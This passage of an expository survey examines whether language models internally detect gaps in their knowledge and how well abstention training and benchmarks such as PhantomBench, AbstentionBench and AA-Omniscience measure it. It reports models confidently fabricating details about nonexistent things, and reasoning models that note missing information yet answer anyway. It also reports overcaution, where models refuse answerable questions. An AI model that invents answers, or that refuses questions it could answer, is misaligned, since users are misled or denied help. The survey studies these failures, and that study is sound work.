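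None of these guarantees covers a possibility that no candidate rule can express, such as an upper temperature limit, which the botanist's threshold model can't represent. She needs a new result, either from her own test or from a mentor who already knows the answer. If she tests the seeds at 10°C and they fail, no threshold rule will fit all three results. She will then know that her set of candidate rules was wrong, but not which rules to add.

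## Whether language models carry an internal sign of unfamiliarity

No learner can detect every gap in its knowledge unaided, but a language model may still have learned to detect some. Its replies are poor evidence of whether it has, because a model can sound confident even when its answer changes each time the question is repeated. Researchers have therefore examined the activity inside models and designed tasks that a model can do well only by using whatever internal sign of uncertainty it has.

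*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) traces this research back at least to 2022. That year, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al.) reported that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice answers agreed well with how often those answers were right. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they could answer it. The predictions worked well on questions like those in the training set and partly carried over to other kinds, but were poorly calibrated there.

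A good prediction doesn't reveal what it was based on. A model might contain a sign that a name is unfamiliar, that some information is missing, or that its answer is wrong, and each would catch different errors:

| What the sign indicates | A question that should trigger it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The name is unfamiliar | Which sport does a certain private citizen play? | A missing fact about somebody famous |
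| Information is missing | How long does a 300-mile drive take, at no stated speed? | A false date that the model learned as if it were true |
| The answer is wrong | Any question the model is about to get wrong | Nothing, if the sign were perfect |

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, seems to decline questions by default and to answer only when something overrides that default. The evidence comes from its *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular athlete or the start of an apology. Researchers can trace how one feature strengthens or suppresses another, and turn features up or down to see how the reply changes.

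When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can find no record of him. Features related to sport push the model towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. These features become active whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. Outside the chat format, the "can't answer" features are not active by default, and the same model completes a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball".

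If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball". When the question is about Batkin, turning up the "known answer" features makes the model name a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When it is about Jordan, turning them down sometimes makes the model reply with a word such as "underspecified".

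The same pathway can cause an error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model names a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features are active, though less so than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough makes the model decline. For a less famous researcher, these features stay inactive and the model declines without any intervention.

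This probably happened because the model recognized Karpathy's name but lacked the fact. Recognition is a reasonable stand-in for knowledge, since a model has usually learned more about people whose names appear often in its training text. But when a user asks for an obscure fact about a famous person, recognition suppresses a refusal that would have been correct.

This pathway is probably only part of the mechanism. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the successful interventions required raising features far above their normal activity.

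### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in the open models Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), from Google, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), from Meta. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

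They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity x at one layer as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that direction for the current input. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. To find a sign of unfamiliarity, the researchers gave each direction a score:

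score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

They then scored each direction by the type of name it handled worst and chose the one with the highest score, so that it had to work for players, films, cities and songs. The resulting "unknown" feature responds to invented titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while a "known" feature found in the same way responds to the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature was also more often active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

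Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to x turns the feature up. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the smallest Gemma model declined nearly every question about unknown names and even declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made it decline far fewer. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but could make the model supply a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers also had to add a change about twice the size of the model's normal activity, so the experiment shows that the features can control refusal, but not how much they do in ordinary use.

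These features existed before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues found them with autoencoders trained on the pretrained models, and the same directions also changed the refusals of the chat versions. This suggests that abstention training linked refusal to a sign that pretraining had already produced, as one would expect on the pessimistic view.

The "unknown" feature affects how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it refuses to answer. Turning it up makes later parts of the model attend less to the name when they look up facts about it. But the model's statements about its own knowledge do not reliably reflect this internal sign. When the researchers asked the smallest Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names.

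An internal sign of unfamiliarity would help when a model is asked for an unrecorded birthday, if the person's name were also unfamiliar. It would give no warning when the question is about Einstein's second Nobel Prize, which doesn't exist, because Einstein's name is familiar.

### Missing information that models fail to act on

A question can lack the information needed to answer it even if every name in it is familiar. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that require several documents when one is missing. They mixed these with answerable questions and measured each model's preference before it wrote anything:

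Δ = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins an abstention

A positive Δ means the model favours answering, and the sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did register a difference. But they still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

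To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model and trained the gates to make Δ separate the two kinds of question better. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They call the components whose gates resisted this pressure the commit-abstain circuit, which is typically about 5% of the model. Components that favour answering are more common in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining come later. They conclude that models answer because the push towards abstaining comes late and is too weak to reverse the preference for answering that has already built up.

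That explanation seems incomplete, because the models also favoured declining 32% of the answerable questions. A weak correction would not explain that error, whereas a noisy sign of unfamiliarity would produce both. Tripling the strength of the components that favour abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless refusals from 32% to about 42%. Removing the components that favour answering caused many more switches from abstaining to answering than the reverse, so they cannot simply be pushing the model towards an answer.

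There is better evidence that the models contain information they don't use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide from the circuit's activity whether to answer. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models, and cut needless refusals from 32% to 13%.

Reasoning models sometimes write that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two open models, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned the missing information.

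| Model and method | Noted the gap | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, told to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen, original | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen, told to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen, trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The original DeepSeek model abstained on only 41% (18.6/45.3) of the questions where its reasoning mentioned the gap. This calculation assumes that every abstention followed such a mention, which was true of all 200 abstentions that people checked. The figure for Qwen was 40%.

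Gu and colleagues address this problem by making the model write down whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. If the verdict is no, the model must abstain. Training rewards the model for following this format, acting in line with its own verdict, and getting the right result. The model loses a point if it declines a question it could have answered.

After this training, both models abstained on more than 99% of the questions where they had noted a gap. But on complete questions, the share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

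After the training, the models almost always acted on known unknowns. Nearly all the remaining errors were on questions where the written reasoning never mentioned that anything was missing, which made up 11% of the total for DeepSeek and 27% for Qwen. DeepSeek mentioned many more gaps after training, but Qwen mentioned no more than when a prompt told it to check. Some of the unmentioned gaps may still have left a trace in the models' internal activity, which Gu and colleagues did not use to measure detection.

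Both experiments concern information that is missing from the question, the accompanying documents, or human knowledge. They do not test whether a model detects that it never learned a particular fact about a famous person, which is what the model failed to do in the Karpathy example.

### Whether one sign covers different kinds of missing information

If models had a single sign for every unanswerable question, developers could learn to read it from a few kinds and then apply it to the rest. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to another. Within a single set, the average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. The results across sets varied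 much more:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with something missing | A second set of such problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| Questions about incomplete passages | A second set of such questions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths problems or incomplete passages | The other of these two kinds | 0.17–0.94 |
| Questions nobody can answer | Maths problems with something missing | 0.46–0.57 |

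The sign therefore carries over reliably between questions that lack information in the same way. How well it carries over between maths problems and passages depends on the model and the layer probed, and the probe sometimes performs far worse than chance.

Kamiński and colleagues do not conclude from the bottom row that models represent unanswerable mysteries separately. They call such questions "known-unknowns", meaning that people know nobody has the answer, such as whether humans invented mathematics or discovered it. The answerable questions are ordinary trivia from a different source, so a classifier that only counts words can tell the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers removed whatever the wording could predict, the probe's score on the maths problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

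Nguyen and colleagues' small network improved on the models' own decisions in all 24 comparisons on two question sets it had not seen in training. One of these new sets mixes questions nobody can answer with ordinary trivia, as does one of the training sets. Kamiński and colleagues found that a word-counting classifier trained on either of these two mixed sets works well on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.9. Some of the network's success on the new mixed set may therefore come from wording it shares with the training set.

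Probes had even more difficulty with conversations. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time, and labelled the point at which the model had enough information for the task. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Probes trained on these conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier based on word counts in the user's messages.

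The researchers also used the probes to decide when a model should abstain on individual questions. In all four models they tried, the probes did better than the models' default behaviour but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure. The main problem was the threshold. For two of the models, a probe trained on other kinds of question flagged at least 94% of the maths problems, answerable or not, and none of the questions from one of the passage sets. Within a set, the probes usually still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones better than chance, but a developer would not know where to set the threshold for a new kind of question.

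### Signs that an answer is wrong

If a model makes a confident error about a familiar person in response to an ordinary question, only an internal sign that the answer itself is wrong could reveal it. Of the possible internal signs, this one has the weakest evidence.

Ferrando and colleagues compared activity in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2B just before right and wrong answers about films, cities and songs, excluding refusals. The best single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, and they found similar features in Gemma 2, a later and larger model. In ordinary text, the same feature activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It therefore looks more like a sign of uncertainty than a detector of falsehood, and it may not activate when the model is wrong but not uncertain.

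A probe trained on labelled right and wrong answers might pick up more, but it would have to work on new kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025). According to Kamiński and colleagues, error detectors that read a model's internal activity did not carry over universally across ten tasks. This is evidence against a single internal marker of truth, although a detector can still be useful on the task it was trained on.

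Ackerman tested whether models can use a sign of likely error without any extra training. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on other questions. It then gets a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the two to get as many right as possible. A model that could detect its own likely errors would pass the teammate the questions it had got wrong in an earlier test.

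Ackerman ran the game on models released in 2024 and 2025, with science and general-knowledge questions. He measured how closely their choices followed their earlier mistakes, after allowing for visible clues to difficulty such as the question's topic and length. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many models scored significantly above zero, but none scored above 0.3. When he compared the choices with the models' earlier uncertainty instead of their mistakes, the best score was nearly 0.5.

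Models often relied on misleading clues instead. Several passed on questions with numerical answers, though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above its better member's, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

A second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked it to choose a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said. After he adjusted for changes that a neutral prompt also produced, the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

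More recent models generally did better in both games, so those released since may do better still. The scores also understate the models' internal signs of error, because a model can have a usable sign and still be reluctant to pass questions on. OpenAI's models, for example, nearly always answered more often than was good for the team.

None of this helps if a model shows no uncertainty when it is wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in models that had learned the right answer. They collected questions that open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters answered correctly six times out of six. They then put each question after distracting text, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. For each measure of certainty, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from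 wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, so a system that abstains below it would still give those wrong answers.

These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different distracting text, about two students preparing for an exam. Of the trivia questions on which Llama 3.1 made a confident error with at least one text, 27% produced one with both, compared with about 4% for errors chosen at random.

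In these cases, the model answers correctly when asked the question plainly, so comparing its two replies would reveal the conflict. This check would not catch a false date that the model gives under every wording, and Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded errors of that kind. They also measured certainty only from the models' outputs, so some confident errors may still leave an internal trace like the one Tan and colleagues' classifier detected.

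## Whether learned abstention carries over to new kinds of gap

The internal signs of missing knowledge work for only some kinds of question, so abstention training that relies on them may also work for only some. Zhang and colleagues called refusal a general skill because it carried over to question sets their models had not trained on. Larger tests now show how a wide range of models respond to different kinds of gap.

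These tests are easier to interpret when a model fails. Developers seldom publish the examples they use in abstention training, so a model that declines a supposedly new kind of question may have generalized from other kinds or may have been trained on that kind directly. If it answers when it should have declined, its training did not teach it to decline that kind of question, whatever the examples were.

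### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

A model can't have learned facts about something nobody has ever mentioned, so any details it gives are made up. Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench on this principle. They started from 17 collections of real medical, scientific and legal terms and real names of things such as festivals, elections and accidents.

They invented terms by joining parts of different words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words in a real term, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They invented names by attaching a rarer word or phrase to a common pattern, which gave "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

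This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared even once. They also limited how often the names could reuse a pattern. That left 62,411 items, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 names.

Absence from Dolma doesn't prove that something doesn't exist, especially since the collection ends in 2023. In a sample of 2,260 items, a model with access to Google flagged 4.6% as real, and 6.9% appeared in Dolma in a slightly different form. Removing either group hardly changed the results. Two people who rated some of the items found the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones, but the invented names sounded less specific than real ones.

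The researchers asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, when it appeared or happened, and where. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of replies that did not abstain. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt, pointed out a problem with the question, asked for context or suggested that the user meant something else. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the replies. On a sample of 120, its classifications matched those of four human judges about as closely as the judges' matched each other.

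Jung and Gonen tested 23 models. They asked six popular open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters about every item, and the others about smaller samples.

### Doubt that depends on the question

The hallucination rate depended heavily on what the question presupposed. The table compares the average rate for the six open models with the rate for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 Google model. Gemini answered questions about 1,060 of the terms and 1,200 of the names.

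| Question | Six open models, all items | Gemini 3.6 Flash, terms | Gemini 3.6 Flash, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16.2% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| What is it? | 33.4% | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| When? | 22.0% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| Where? | 28.7% | 27.1% | 27.7% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash explained 441 invented terms, but treated only 67 invented terms as real when asked whether they existed. It therefore doubted or denied the existence of at least 374 (85%) of the terms it explained. Most of these errors look like failures to act on doubt rather than unknown unknowns.

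The low rates on the existence question may have a less flattering explanation. Asking whether something exists hints that it may not, and a model that always answered "no" would score 0%. Jung and Gonen's comparison with common real concepts suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because many models abstained far more often on invented items. But that comparison averages over all four questions, so it doesn't show how much the hint contributes.

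Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated even more often when asked why a term had its name, what people used it for or how it related to other concepts than when asked about dates and places. They suggest this is because a wider range of answers to the first three questions would sound plausible.

Hallucination rates varied widely between similar models. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, had an overall rate of 73.3%, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, had a rate of 7.3%. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemma 2 had a rate of about 17%, much lower than Gemma 3's, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of eight comparisons.

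### Larger, specialized and reasoning models

Increasing model size helped only up to a point. Qwen 3 models supplied a place for 33% of invented names at 1.7 billion parameters, 16% at 14 billion and 43% at 32 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 51% of the invented terms and one with 8 billion explained 26%, though the two come from different releases. Larger models know more, so answering is more often the right choice for them, and they may carry that habit over to questions they know nothing about.

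One might expect a model trained on medicine or law to be better at spotting a bogus term in its own field. The results were mixed:

| Specialized model | Field | Hallucination rate | Rate for the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Medicine | 47% | 90% |
| BioMistral 7B | Medicine | 76% | 67% |
| SaulLM 7B | Law | 90% | 64% |

Reasoning models had an especially wide gap between the questions. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B treated only 4% of the invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but gave a place of origin or use for 73%. The second figure fell to 44% at medium effort, but that improvement is hard to trust because the model ran out of space on three quarters of its replies to that question, and the 44% covers only the replies it finished.

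### Caution about real things

A model can also do well on PhantomBench by declining to answer too often. The models that abstained most often on invented items, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Some of their success therefore came from general caution, which also means users get fewer correct answers.

Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, abstention rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare real concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common ones. Models also tended to abstain in similar ways on invented and rare items. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the thing existed but said the question did not apply to it.

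This correlation between abstention rates on invented and rare terms is some evidence that abstention carries over from one kind of gap to another, perhaps because both kinds of term activate an internal sign of unfamiliarity. It also makes invented terms a convenient substitute for rare ones, because answers about rare terms take a lot of work to check. But the correlation doesn't show that the abstentions were right, since a model may abstain on a rare concept it could have explained correctly.

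Jung and Gonen also found false information in 11 of the 64 abstaining replies they checked. In one example, Qwen 3 correctly expressed doubt that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

They also noticed that chatbots that search the web before answering often avoid these errors, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect searching to help less with rare terms that return a few matches and with languages other than English. Privacy or security concerns also prevent some organizations from letting a model search.

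### Six reasons to decline

Every PhantomBench question has the same flaw, which is that its subject does not exist. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested a much wider range. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more, for a total of 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should decline. They sorted the questions into six groups:

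| Reason to decline | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
| The question assumes something false | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon record? |
| The answer depends on personal opinion | Which city is the most beautiful? |
| The context lacks a necessary detail | A dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should it get? |
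| The user's meaning is unclear | How big is Georgia? |

The researchers made some of the questions by taking ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question, so a problem about a farmer's eggs might become just "How many eggs does she have left?" They measured how often each model abstained on the unanswerable questions, counting a request for the missing information as abstention. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

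Abstention scores for 20 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, varied far more across kinds of question than would be expected if abstention were a single skill. They ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of incomplete medical cases. No model was consistently the best. In the Llama family, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to the average score.

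Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were made from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When a problem lacked necessary information, the models often made it up and solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

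The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. But the pattern fits Gu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models often note a gap and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models internally register whether a problem has a solution but fail to say when it has none. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite, checkable answers. If so, the weakness can be corrected, as Gu and colleagues' training suggests.

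A prompt that described when a model should decline also increased abstention, without causing many more needless refusals. The models could evidently recognize more of these gaps than they had been acting on. But such a prompt helps most obviously with the situations it describes, which someone has to think of in advance.

### A kind of question that training made worse

The most direct evidence about transfer comes from Tulu 3, because its developers published its training data and copies of the model from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested those copies and found that training by example, followed by training on preferences, made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question but less often on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. Abstention on those questions dropped sharply during training by example.

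Kirichenko and colleagues think the training data may have contained too few questions with incomplete contexts. If so, the model learned to decline several kinds of question but did not learn to do the same when the context was incomplete. Thousands of examples with complete contexts may also have taught it that questions with a context always have an answer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding more questions with incomplete contexts and retraining the model.

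The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention further. A skill that a model learns in one stage of training can therefore weaken in the next, even if no one intends it.

### Hard facts and the meaning of a hallucination rate

The most recent results for leading models come from a test of difficult facts in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. It is the work of Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

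wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 50. PhantomBench has no right answers to exclude, so the two tests' rates are not comparable.

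Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it did not get right and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50%. Three weeks later, in November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All these figures are from version 1.1 of the test. The figures marked "about" and those in the last column were calculated from the published scores.

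| Model (effort setting) | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | between 65% and 79% | 59% | between 12% and 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects its rank, since only Fable 5.2 was more accurate. It was right on at least 65% of the questions, and its rate of 59% is the share of the remaining questions on which it guessed wrongly.

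A model can get a low rate by refusing to answer many questions. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

Gemini 4 Carbon differs because it answered 58% of the questions correctly. About 93% of its attempted answers were right, compared with about 79% for Opus 5.5. In 2025, Yona and colleagues found no model that combined high accuracy with few errors, but Carbon comes much closer. These scores don't show how many correct answers it missed by declining questions.

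The rate also depends on the model's settings and the version of the test. At medium effort, Carbon's rate was 4% instead of 11%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for that model on the previous version. On version 1.1, its rate was 4% and its accuracy was 48%. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, going from 51% to 50%. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The corrections may have helped Argon most, because when a model makes few errors, faulty questions would account for a larger share of them.

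When this test came out in November 2025, even the best model scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Fable 5.2 now has a net score of 67 on a version without the easiest questions. It leads mainly by knowing more, since it still guesses on over half of the questions it doesn't get right. The Gemini models do well largely by declining to answer. Developers can evidently get a capable model to decline most of the hard factual questions it would otherwise get wrong, but this kind of gap is familiar, and they can easily produce training examples for it.

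### Events after training ends

Even a model that was right about everything when its training ended develops gaps as the world changes. Suppose a model learned who led a certain country, and that leader has since lost an election. The model read the old name thousands of times, so it repeats the name consistently and with high confidence. The internal signs of ignorance that researchers have found would not appear, because the country is familiar, the question is complete, and the answer was true when the model learned it.

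AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers have changed since the latest date covered by the models' training data, and Kirichenko and colleagues counted these as questions to decline. On this dataset, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often when they should have. Knowing more past facts apparently made them more willing to assume those facts were still true.

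A model could still handle these questions by reasoning about time. Suppose leaders in that country change every five years on average, at a constant rate, and the model's training text ended 18 months ago. The chance that its answer is out of date is

1 − e^(−1.5/5) ≈ 26%

The model should therefore be about 74% confident in the name, no matter how often the name appeared in its training text, and should also give the date of its information. This turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown without giving the model any newer information. But the calculation requires today's date, which the model cannot get from its training text. If it assumes that no time has passed, it will put the chance of a change at zero.

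In February 2023, a user who wanted to see the new *Avatar* film posted screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot saying that the film was not out yet and insisting that the year was still 2022. This is only one anecdote, but it shows why giving a model the date may not be enough, since the model must also rely on that date when its training text suggests an earlier one.

A term coined after a model's training ends will look to the model much like one of Jung and Gonen's invented terms. PhantomBench counts it as a success when a model says that no such thing exists, but that answer would be false for a new drug or a recent earthquake. In both cases, it would be better for the model to say that it doesn't recognize the name, which may be newer than its training. Rewarding flat denials of invented terms could make a model worse at dealing with real new ones.

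### Gaps that no test contains

A test can include only the kinds of gap that its designers know about, and Kirichenko and colleagues say that their six groups are not exhaustive. A developer could train a model to decline questions from five of these groups, test it on the sixth, and repeat this with each group left out in turn. If the model abstains on 70% of the unanswerable questions in the group left out, that is good evidence that the skill carries over among those six.

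She would have to assume that a kind of gap nobody has thought of resembles the six in order to predict how the model will do on it. She has reason to doubt this, because the six are not a random sample of all kinds. Researchers included them because somebody had noticed that such questions cause trouble and could tell when a model ought to decline. Failures that nobody notices leave no record, so researchers cannot estimate how many there are.

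If examiners share a model's mistake, they can reward it and mark down a model that expresses doubt. Examiners in 1970, for example, would probably have shared a model's mistake about the cause of stomach ulcers.

Good results also become weaker evidence of transfer once a test is public, since developers can train on questions of the same kind. Jung and Gonen's method can generate new invented terms whenever the old ones become familiar, which prevents a model from memorizing the list. But a developer could use the same method to create thousands of training examples.

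For a harder test, a developer could ask outsiders who have not seen the training examples to write questions after training is complete. They would probably find some kinds of gap the developer missed, but only kinds that at least one of them could think of.

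## Whether outside help can replace self-knowledge

A person doesn't have to notice her own mistakes if something else catches them. Maya was sure that her train left at nine, and introspection would not have corrected her. A friend with the new timetable could have, and so could a habit of checking it before every journey. She would also have caught the train if she always arrived half an hour early. All of these remedies have counterparts for AI systems, and none obviously requires a system to recognize its own gaps.

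### Paying people to find confident errors

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned the search for a model's confident errors into a game with paid players. One model they tested rates web pages for hate speech so that companies can avoid advertising on them. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the model correctly identifies 95% of hateful pages, someone reading pages at random will need to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless.

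Inspectors usually save effort by reading the pages the program is least sure about. They find its known unknowns this way, but they are less likely to read the pages where it is confident and wrong.

Attenberg and colleagues instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to submit pages that the program would get wrong. They paid 1 cent for every five pages and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed. The early versions went badly. Workers had to wait up to a few hours to find out whether they had earned a bonus. When the researchers began showing the program's classification immediately, workers submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Others submitted random pages and claimed that the program was wrong.

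The final version set a separate task for each kind of error and tied the bonus to the program's confidence, so that a mistake made with 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents. The researchers compared the results with a standard inspection, which samples pages evenly across all levels of confidence. They did the same for a second program that detects adult content.

| Program | Errors among inspected pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
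|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. In most of the errors that the standard inspection found, the program had come close to classifying the page correctly. An inspector could have found more errors by reading only low-confidence pages, but would then have found even fewer of the errors the program was confident about.

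The errors the workers found followed patterns. A new classifier trained on some of them could tell the missed offensive pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones in the rest. It did poorly on the errors found by the standard inspection, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of mistakes. The patterns are encouraging for anyone who hopes to train on confident errors, though separating two kinds of error is easier than separating errors from correct verdicts.

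### Searching for errors systematically

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, let an algorithm decide where to look and asked people only for the right answers. In one test they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. It learned to rely on colour, so it confidently called a white dog a cat. Their method works as follows:

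1. Collect the pictures that the classifier labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence, and group those with similar features and similar confidence.
2. Have a person check one picture from each group.
3. Give each group a score, and check another picture from the group with the highest score.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out. In the tests, it covered a fifth of the pictures.

In its standard form, the score is

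average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of checks and n is the number in that group. Lakkaraju and colleagues adjust this to allow for groups running out of pictures. In the picture test, finding an error earned 0.8 and checking a correct label cost 0.2.

Suppose the search has checked ten brown dogs and found eight errors, and ten white cats and found none. The average payoffs are 0.6 and −0.2, and the second term is 0.77 for both groups. The scores are 1.37 and 0.57, so the next check goes to the brown dogs. The white cats' second term grows slowly while that group goes unchecked, so the search will eventually return to them.

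The real search behaved much like this. It checked many brown dogs, worked through the white chihuahuas until none were left, and checked few of the white cats. It outperformed random checking and checking the least confident labels. It also outperformed two methods that picked the pictures least like the training data, even though, unlike the search, they had access to that data.

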